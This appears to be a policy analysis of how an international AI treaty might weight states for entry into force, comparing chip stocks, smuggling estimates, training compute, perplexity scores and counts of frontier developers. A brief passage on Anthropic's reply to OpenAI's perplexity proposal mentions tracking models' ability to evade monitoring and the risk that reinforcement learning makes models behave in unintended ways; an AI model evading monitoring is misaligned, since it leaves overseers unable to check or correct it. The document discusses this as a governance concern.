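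Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as 何 explains, so a chip bound for Texas or Malaysia has to cross a border and usually leaves a customs record. Epoch AI uses these records to estimate how many chips each country has received, and adds data on domestic production to cover chips that never leave the country where they were made. The estimate totals arrivals over several years and does not directly measure which chips are running today. This is not a serious flaw, because most of the world's AI chips are so new that few can have been retired.

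Epoch AI's summary of the estimate mentions Chinese-made chips but not smuggled ones, which customs records would count inconsistently. A server smuggled through Malaysia probably appears first among Malaysia's imports. Whether it later counts as Chinese depends on which country's records the analyst trusts. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports. If neither country records the onward shipment, the chips stay in Malaysia's total. The 10% for China may therefore include some smuggled chips, but not necessarily all of them.

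With 72% of the chips, the United States could block entry into force at any threshold above 28% and meet any threshold up to 72% alone. China, with about 10%, could block it only at a threshold above about 90%. A treaty that required 75% could enter into force with the United States and a few of its allies, without China.

That is a strange result for a treaty whose main purpose would be mutual restraint between those two countries. A threshold just above 90% would give both of them a veto, but it would also give one to any group of states with a tenth of the chips, and China's veto would depend on whether its true share was 9% or 11%.

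### Location, owner or user

The customs estimate goes by location. Attributing chips by owner or by user would give different shares.

| Attribution rule | United States | China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% of compute acquired since 2022 | about 10% | customs records miss some smuggled chips |
| Owner | more than 71% at the end of 2025 | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | joint ventures and shell companies |
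| User | no national estimate | no national estimate | rental contracts are private and change quickly |

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The American total must be higher than 71%, because SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave also own chips. The 71% is close to the 72% by location only by coincidence, since American companies often build data centres abroad and some foreign companies own chips in the United States. For China, Epoch AI counts only chips that mainland companies bought openly, and leaves out any capacity they rent in other countries.

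Estimates of chips by user are much less complete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI divisions of Meta and SpaceX. All five are American, so a treaty that credited chips to their users would lack comparable figures for the country whose share is most uncertain.

If an American cloud company builds a data centre with 200,000 H100e in Abu Dhabi and rents all of it to a Chinese developer, the chips belong to the United Arab Emirates by location, the United States by ownership, and China by use. American cloud companies already build abroad, and Chinese customers already rent chips outside China. As of April 2026, American export controls generally permitted such rentals, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose, according to Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown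 to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. If the report was right, a treaty that counted chips by location would have added those chips to Malaysia's weight, even though the training project was Chinese.

Which state is credited with a chip should depend mainly on which government can stop its misuse. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where a company has its headquarters from where production takes place. Companies based in Switzerland have nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection is enough to establish government control. A rule based on either one will therefore sometimes credit a state with chips it can't direct.

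Location still seems the best of the three for a treaty that restricts what happens in data centres. The host government can send inspectors, cut the power or seize the hardware, whoever the tenant is. A small host might be reluctant to offend a large foreign investor. But a host that refuses to join could shelter the projects that the treaty forbids elsewhere, which is a good reason to count its chips.

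Counting accelerators by owner has one advantage, which is that the United States can give orders to American companies wherever their chips are. But ownership is often unclear. Outside investors may co-own a data centre with the technology company that runs it, sometimes through a company set up just for that purpose. Epoch AI assigns owners without strict legal criteria and warns against using its figures to judge companies' finances. An official count would need a stricter rule, and governments could then argue over shell companies, as they have over ships.

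A user rule comes closest to identifying who is responsible for a training run, but it would be the easiest to manipulate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e. Both companies are American, so no national share changed. Had the tenant been foreign, the contract would have moved about 1.5% of the world's stock, as of the end of 2025, from one state to another at once. Governments that wanted to change their weight before a deadline could encourage such contracts, which would be even easier to arrange than a change of flag.

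### How closely the stock tracks the risk

Chips limit both the size of the models a developer can train and the number of copies it can run afterwards, so installed chips are a broader measure than training compute. Weighting states by installed chips suits a treaty that restricts chip clusters, such as the If Anyone Builds It draft, about as well as weighting them by consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals suited the Montreal Protocol.

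Installed accelerators are a much looser measure of frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that the five American developers with the most chips were using less than half of the capacity then in operation. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's stock, but roughly half of that served other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements and videos to show people. A state can therefore have a large share of the world's chips mainly because a social network runs its recommendation system there. Other companies' chips ran freely available models, or models for biology and robotics. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, but even sizeable errors would not change the conclusion.

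A defender of the measure could reply that companies can switch the same chips to frontier work. Meta moved in that direction when it made frontier AI a priority in late 2025. On this view, the installed stock shows what a state's companies could do if they chose to, which is what matters for a treaty meant to prevent a sudden breakout. The reply is fairly convincing for large modern clusters but less so for old chips scattered across many small sites, which are hard to combine for a single training run.

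The installed stock of accelerators could also become a better measure of frontier AI over time. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is not a forecast, since such growth would require enormous spending.

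A more basic problem is that a small share of the stock is still a great deal of computation. Take 1% of 20 million H100e, which is 200,000, and run it for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of its rated speed. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each H100e, the total is

200,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 7×10²⁶ FLOP

This is nearly 700 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the If Anyone Builds It draft. The same chips would reach that limit in about three and a half hours. A state could plausibly engineer a cluster of this size, because Colossus 1 alone is 50% larger. If the world's stock tripled, a state that kept its 1% share could perform three times as much computation in the same 100 days.

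No realistic threshold can therefore make the states outside the treaty harmless. With a 90% threshold, they could still have up to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even with a 99% threshold, they could have two thirds of Colossus 1's capacity.

How much this matters depends on what governments fear. If they mainly fear losing a race, relative capacity is the right measure, because a rival with 1% of the chips is unlikely to overtake a coalition with most of the rest. A government that thinks any sufficiently advanced system could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it, should worry about the absolute amount of computation outside the treaty. A threshold based on shares can't address that, so the treaty would need other tools, such as a refusal to sell chips to non-parties.

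### Fast growth, slower shares

AI chips are accumulating at a rate that no earlier treaty had to deal with. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A later analysis, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

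If the world's stock of AI chips triples every year, two thirds of them are less than a year old. A treaty that fixed its figures at adoption and took three years to enter into force would weight states by a count covering less than 4% of the chips that existed by then.

The formula uses national shares, which have changed much less than the total. According to 何, the United States has taken 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 and took 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. The share that Chinese companies own has fallen over time. Shares have changed more further down the ranking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that Britain, Germany and Japan, which were traditionally strong in supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers. They might resent a quantity that recorded their decline, but none of them is close to having a veto.

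The American veto would be very hard to lose. At a threshold of 55%, the United States would lose it only if its share of the world's stock fell to 45%. If the stock tripled in a year, its share would fall that far only if it received less than 32% of the new chips, compared with the 78% it has been getting. Similarly, China would need about a third of all new chips, more than three times its recent share, to gain a veto within a year at a 75% threshold.

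China's share is less secure than these sums suggest, because it depends partly on US decisions. The United States can reduce it by refusing export licences and raise it by granting them, and China has also held back imports. No flag state could shrink a rival's merchant fleet in this way. A government could lower China's weight by tightening its export rules for a year before the reference date. Drafters could prevent this by choosing a reference date that had already passed when negotiations began, as they did for Kyoto, although the figures would then be even older when the treaty entered into force.

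### Chips in warehouses and on drawing boards

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips. Manufacturers mostly don't disclose their sales figures, though Nvidia discloses more than the others, so Epoch AI estimates sales from company earnings, analysts' research and press reports. It describes all of its figures as estimates, often with considerable uncertainty. They cover the largest chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but omit smaller ones.

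Sales figures also include chips that have not been installed yet, because vendors often record a sale when they deliver to the company that assembles the servers, weeks or months before installation. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and only about 12 million if it was six. If the treaty counted only working chips, a uniform delay would lower most states' totals by a similar proportion and barely change their shares, but a state in the middle of a building boom would lose more than the others.

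Chips stored in Hong Kong could be hard to count under this rule. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there, waiting for shipment to the mainland. Beijing had admitted some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 performs arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the stockpile comes to about 600,000 H100 equivalents. Hong Kong is part of China but is a separate customs territory, and trade records list it separately. A treaty would have to specify whether those chips count for China, and whether they count at all before they are installed.

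Counting planned data centres can distort the ranking even more. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts and held about 1.7 million H100e. At the same ratio, the completed campus would hold about 4.5 million, which is more than a fifth of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and more than twice what China had then. A ranking that includes planned clusters can therefore put the United Arab Emirates second, ahead of China, years before most of the chips arrive.

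Such rankings also favour countries that announce their plans. Staff of the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, charted existing and planned clusters separately. They left China out of the chart of planned clusters because there was too little information, and treated even their figures for existing Chinese clusters as lower bounds. A treaty should likewise separate the two and give no weight to planned clusters, since a government could otherwise gain influence just by announcing them.

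Even careful summaries can mix working chips with planned ones. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres, operating or under construction in July 2026, represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That would put the world total at about 44 million, more than double the amount sold by the end of 2025. But if part of the 12 million was still under construction, the percentage counts future chips as a share of deployed ones. The same figure implies that a count of well-known sites would miss nearly three quarters of the chips.

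### How much smuggling changes China's share

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the figures for any major state. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It first used indictments and investigative journalism to list alleged cases in which chips left legitimate supply chains, which totaled about 280,000 H100e. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases, assuming that investigators find roughly a quarter of cases, and got a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first method.

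Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the listed H100e. In one, employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported more chips than Nvidia later found at its sites. Most of the allegations on the list have not been proven in court. The assumed detection rate is an educated guess that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators actually find 80% of diversions, or only 10%, the estimate changes a great deal.

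Other estimates fall within the range. Epoch AI cites a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100e, which built on earlier work at the Center for a New American Security. In *No Red Flags*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 1.3 million H100e. The 1.5-gigawatt figure appeared in December 2026, however, and probably includes chips that arrived after 2025.

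Crediting smuggled chips to China raises its share and lowers the shares of other countries. It doesn't change the total, because smugglers get their chips from someone who bought them from Nvidia, so the chips are already among the 20 million sold. Epoch AI equates nearly 300,000 H100e with about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million.

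| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's stock (H100e) | China's share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 million | 6% |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.49 million | 7.5% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 9.3% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 14% |

China's estimated share is 7.5% at the low end and 14% at the high end, with a median of 9.3%. At a threshold of 90%, China would need more than 10% to have a veto, so it would have one at the high end but not at the median or the low end. At a threshold of 75%, it would have no veto even at the high end if every other state ratified. But if other states with 15% of the chips had already refused, China could block the treaty with more than 10%, and the outcome would again depend on chips that nobody has counted. The United States would have a veto in all of these cases.

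The errors are far larger than the one that caused trouble over the Ballast Water Convention. Negotiators could reduce the danger by choosing a threshold well away from any plausible total, or by agreeing on rough national figures in advance, as they did for the Paris Agreement.

Tracking the location of chips could also supply the national totals a treaty would need. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes growing interest among American policymakers in location tracking as a way for regulators to catch smugglers. But it could supply those totals only if governments let outsiders track the chips in their data centres, and China has little reason to agree to an American enforcement tool.

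If the weights relied on declarations, China would have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that reached it in breach of American law to claim its full weight. Selling them isn't illegal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, but American investigators would learn from an honest declaration how many had got through, which could lead to tighter controls. A Chinese government that cared more about its supply of chips than about its influence over when the treaty takes effect would probably declare too few.

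## Should states be weighted by the compute used in their largest training runs?

A treaty that caps training runs could weight states by the compute their developers have used in training. This measure reflects the danger better than a count of chips, because it excludes processors that choose which videos to show people, and it follows the Montreal Protocol in counting what the treaty restricts. But a finished run leaves only a file of parameters and whatever records the developer kept, so inspectors can't measure it afterward as directly as they can count chips. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has also weakened the case for judging what a model can do by the size of its training run.

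### Three ways to add up runs

Drafters could credit each state with the compute used in its largest run, in its ten largest runs combined, or in all its runs above a line such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose developers in Arden, one of the three invented countries from earlier, have completed one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nine of 5 × 10²⁵. Borland has four runs of 10²⁶, and Corvia has ten of 10²⁶ and twenty of 3 × 10²⁵. Then a developer in Borland completes a run of 10²⁷, twice the size of any before it.

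| Quantity counted | Arden / Borland / Corvia before | Arden / Borland / Corvia after | Indispensable at T = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 71 / 14 / 14% | 31 / 63 / 6% | Arden, then Borland |
| Ten largest runs | 40 / 17 / 43% | 28 / 42 / 30% | nobody, before or after |
| All runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 / 14 / 54% | 24 / 35 / 41% | Corvia, then nobody |

The largest run is the easiest figure to explain but the least stable, since a single project raises Borland's share from 14% to 63%. Adding up ten runs reduces the jump, though Borland still gains 25 points. The sum of all runs depends heavily on the threshold for counting a run. At 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only Arden's big run would have counted before Borland's, giving Arden a 100% share.

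The usual source for real countries' training compute is Epoch AI's database of notable models. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the database's estimates by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute. Other states would therefore have very little weight under either sum. They would do somewhat better if the treaty counted only the largest run, because a country with one fairly large run would not lose weight for having no others.

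The United States very probably leads China under all three versions, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that American models use the most computation, but notes that the comparison is shaky for recent years because American developers have not reported their figures. Poleg's totals include only models for which Epoch AI has a numerical estimate, so even a huge run without one adds nothing to its country's share. A precise percentage for either country would therefore mean little.

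China could quickly gain a veto under this measure by using a small share of its chips. Suppose that the largest American run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that other countries' weights are negligible. At a threshold of 75%, China needs more than a quarter of the total for a veto, so its largest run would have to exceed a third of the American one, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If chips work at 40% of their rated speed, as in the previous section's example, about 49,000 H100-equivalents could complete that run in 100 days. This is roughly 4% of the chips that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. If the treaty counted each state's ten largest runs, and the American ones together used four times as much compute as the largest, China would need about 16% of those chips. If the treaty counted installed chips instead, China would have to obtain about a third of all the new chips in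 the world for a year to gain the same veto.

The sum assumes that Chinese chips can work together in one training run about as well as Nvidia's, which is doubtful for some of them. Even so, China could gain a veto in a few months with hardware it already has.

### Why regulators count FLOP

Regulators began using training compute because larger runs had for years produced more capable models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer can contest this. In support of such thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued the same year that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it before training, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. They recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve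 a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

A regulatory filter can tolerate errors that a weighted threshold can't, because later tests can correct them. If a regulator flags a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork. An entry-into-force clause has no later tests, so the FLOP figure directly determines a state's power to hold up the treaty.

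### What the size of a run leaves out

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems and writing computer programs, and training reinforces whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning became much more important after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way.

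A treaty could still use a FLOP count as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning also takes FLOP and the treaty could include them. But it blurs the definition of training. A model may have to produce thousands of attempts at a task before its parameters are adjusted, and only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense. A treaty that counted only the adjustment would miss much of the computation. If it also counted the attempts, inspectors would have to tell them apart from the almost identical work of answering customers.

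Reasoning models can also do better when they spend more computation on an answer, so what a state can do with a model depends on the chips it has after training. If Arden and Corvia used the same amount of compute to train their largest models, but Arden can run a million copies and Corvia a thousand, weighting by training compute would treat them as equals even though Arden is much more powerful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing capacity roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and running models for users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

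A final training run can account for only a small part of the computing capacity a developer uses, according to Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American developers in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
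| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Anthropic's median capacity, running at 40% of its rated speed, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

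A treaty could instead count all the compute that developers use for research and development, including experiments and failed runs. This total would be more relevant to the risk than the final runs alone, and one new project would change states' shares less, but it would be harder to establish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers their capacity from electrical power and spending, with some guesswork. Developers also mostly keep secret how they divide their chips between research and serving customers.

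### Better algorithms and borrowed models

McCandlish concluded from Anthropic's figures that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, which made compute a less accurate guide to the frontier than outsiders expected. A regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss quite capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, even though it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. McCandlish still thinks compute is fundamental to AI research, but he objects to rules based only on the size of a single run.

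Some people read the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous, or already are. A reply points out that McCandlish was describing most of the year's models, so the largest ones may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That correction is fair, but a high compute threshold would still miss models trained with less.

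Algorithmic progress does less harm to shares than to fixed limits, provided that it reaches everyone. If every developer needs half as much computation for the same result, all the totals halve and the shares stay the same. But shares are distorted when one country's developers are more efficient than another's. Suppose that Arden and Corvia train equally capable models, but Arden uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Corvia only 3 × 10²⁵. Arden gets 75% of the weight and Corvia 25%, so Corvia has less influence because its developers wasted less computation. This may already be a problem, since Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

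Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, creates a similar gap. The second model can pick up much of the first one's ability with a fraction of the computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, openly did this in January 2025, using its large R1 model to write training examples for several smaller ones. Two of those were versions of Llama, which the American company Meta had pretrained. A treaty that credited China only with the extra training would have recorded very little computation, although the resulting models drew on both R1 and Llama, which each took a lot of computation to train. If the treaty credited China with all of that computation, it would have to count Meta's share twice or subtract it from the United States' total.

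### How outsiders estimate a run

Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. All three are among the developers whose runs would matter most to a threshold. Anthropic's statement of December 2026 is a partial exception, but it gives an upper limit for most of a year's models without a figure for each. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that even this limited disclosure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage.

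Epoch AI uses three methods when a developer publishes no figure, and each needs different information. The first counts arithmetic operations. For most language models, pretraining takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If only some of the parameters are active for each token, as in many recent models, the formula uses the active ones. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and it can't be used without the developer's figures for parameters and tokens.

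The second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the fraction of that speed they reach and the length of the run. Suppose outsiders know a developer used 100,000 H100s, but not whether the run lasted 60 days or 120, or whether the chips worked at 30% of their rated speed or 50%. The run could then be anything from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If this was the largest American run and the largest Chinese one was known to be 10²⁶ FLOP, China's share would be between 16% and 39%. With a 75% threshold for entry into force, China could block the treaty if its share was 39% but not if it was 16%.

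When neither method is possible, Epoch AI can infer a model's training compute from its test scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. That is reasonable for studying trends, but it would be circular in a treaty that uses compute as a stand-in for capability, because the compute would itself be estimated from capability. The method should also overestimate compute for any developer that trains unusually efficiently, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed.

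Estimates of training compute are less certain than the chip count, because the largest term in the sum could be wrong by a factor of three. The uncertainty in the chip count came mainly from smuggled chips, and the United States kept its veto under every plausible correction.

### Which state gets the credit

Crediting a training run to the developer's home state seems better than crediting it to the state where the run takes place. Location suits chips because the host government can control the data centre, but a trained model is only a file, which the developer can take home. Developers like OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, so they could move their next run abroad if the host of the last one joined a strict treaty. The developer's home government could still give it orders after the move. However, the home-state rule would give no weight to a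 host that knowingly shelters such runs.

Databases differ on how to attribute a model developed in more than one country. Stanford HAI associates a model with a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a model with American and Canadian authors counts once for each country. Poleg divides such a model's compute equally between the countries. Stanford HAI's rule would count a joint run of 10²⁶ FLOP twice, adding 2 × 10²⁶ to the world total. Equal division avoids this double counting, but a single Canadian co-author could shift to Canada half the compute of a run that an American company paid for.

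Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one state because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI lists the United Kingdom in the country column for DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, while Stanford HAI's tally of organisations puts DeepMind's research under Google. Britain could have one of the largest weights in the treaty if it got full credit for DeepMind's models, and would have almost none otherwise.

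### Splitting, hiding and padding

Governments that wanted to keep the treaty from entering into force would have a reason to report more training compute, and they could do the extra training cheaply. At the same 40% of rated speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. If a chip costs two dollars an hour to rent, that comes to $140 million, which is a small amount for a state that wants a veto. The run wouldn't have to produce anything useful. Its developer could generate huge numbers of attempts at easy problems and train on a few of them, and an inspector would struggle to prove that this was pointless. Inflating a chip count, by contrast, would require a government to acquire the chips.

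With a FLOP threshold, developers can also gain by redrawing the boundaries between runs. Ten runs of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP count for nothing under a threshold of 10²⁵, but they count for 9 × 10²⁵ if the developer presents them as ten stages of one project. A developer could also split a large run by stopping it partway, saving the model and calling the rest a separate run. A company might do that to stay below a domestic legal limit, and a government might encourage it if the figures also set its fees or obligations under the treaty. Drafters could deal with most of the splitting by requiring states to add up all the computation behind a finished model. They would then need a rule for models that share the same pretraining, or developers could count that pretraining once for each model.

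A training run is easier to hide than the data centre where it happens. Satellite pictures and electricity use can reveal that a data centre exists and is busy, but training a model and serving millions of users can look much the same from outside. A military laboratory could secretly finish a large run on chips that everybody had already counted.

A reference date in the past would prevent states from padding their training runs, since nobody can add compute to a run that is over. It would not help much with verification, because inspectors who arrive a year later can still count most of the chips in a building but have to trust the logs for a training run.

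### Measuring the models themselves

Since compute is only a stand-in for capability, drafters might prefer to measure capability. The best-developed recent proposal comes from OpenAI, and it was meant for pacing AI companies, not for weighting states. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

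log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and lower is better. Perplexity itself is e raised to that number. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the model's typical probability for the right token rose from about 40% to 47%, so small changes in the score can accompany very large changes in ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's score has fallen about seven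 times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A state's standing by this measure could change a great deal while its parliament debated ratification.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they back perplexity as the shared measure but do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

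Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- Loss does not register reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
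- Developers could change their training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will behave in ways their developers did not intend.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants to track how much of the development of new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

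Kaplan's first objection applies to a treaty's weights as much as to a limit, and the figures are hard to dispute. The second applies much less. A company facing a limit wants a bad score, but a state that wants a veto needs a good one. Faking a good score on secret test text is harder than deliberately getting a bad one, because the state would have to steal the text and train on it. The third objection has little force here because a weight doesn't forbid anything.

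Comparing developers is a bigger obstacle. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. OpenAI, for example, uses test text from its own codebase. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. The same post quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

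Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are less worried about comparison because they think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. They worry more about gaming. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would catch that example, but catching subtler versions might require reading the training code and data. The three still support the proposal as a start. For a treaty threshold, auditors would need access to the code and data before the treaty had given anyone a right to it.

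### Why a capability score does not give a share

Even a perfect capability score would not fit the share formula, which divides each state's amount by a world total. Tonnes of emissions and numbers of chips can be added across states, but adding the scores of two models that each have a log-perplexity of 0.80 gives no meaningful total. If the best models in Arden, Borland and Corvia scored 0.76, 0.80 and 0.90 on the same text, for example, drafters would have to invent a way to convert those scores into amounts, and each state's share would depend on the method they chose.

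| How the treaty converts the score | Arden | Borland | Corvia | Indispensable at T = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 divided by log-perplexity | 36% | 34% | 30% | nobody |
| Distance below 1.00 | 44% | 37% | 19% | nobody |
| Distance below 0.91 (GPT-4's level) | 56% | 41% | 4% | Arden |

The models are the same in every row. Test-based scores have the same weakness. On Kaplan's figures, o3 and GPT-4.5 would split the weight 52 to 48 if a treaty used the scores as they stand, or 69 to 31 if it counted only points above GPT-4o's 127. Neither split is more correct, and governments would notice which one favoured them.

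A capability score works better for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a country has a developer whose models reach a given level. Drafters could weight each country by its number of such developers, which avoids the conversion problem. However, a country would gain or lose a whole unit of weight when one model scored just above or below the threshold.

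## Should states be weighted by the number of frontier developers based there?

Counting developers is the easiest of the four options to explain. A treaty binds states, but companies do most of the work that an AI treaty would restrain, so the governments that matter most are those that can give these companies orders. There are few such companies, and their names are public. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, notes that one or two developers at a time have led the company's index for most of the period since late 2022. Counting developers would not require estimates of how many chips had been smuggled or how long a training run had lasted. It also suits restrictions on research better than counting hardware does.

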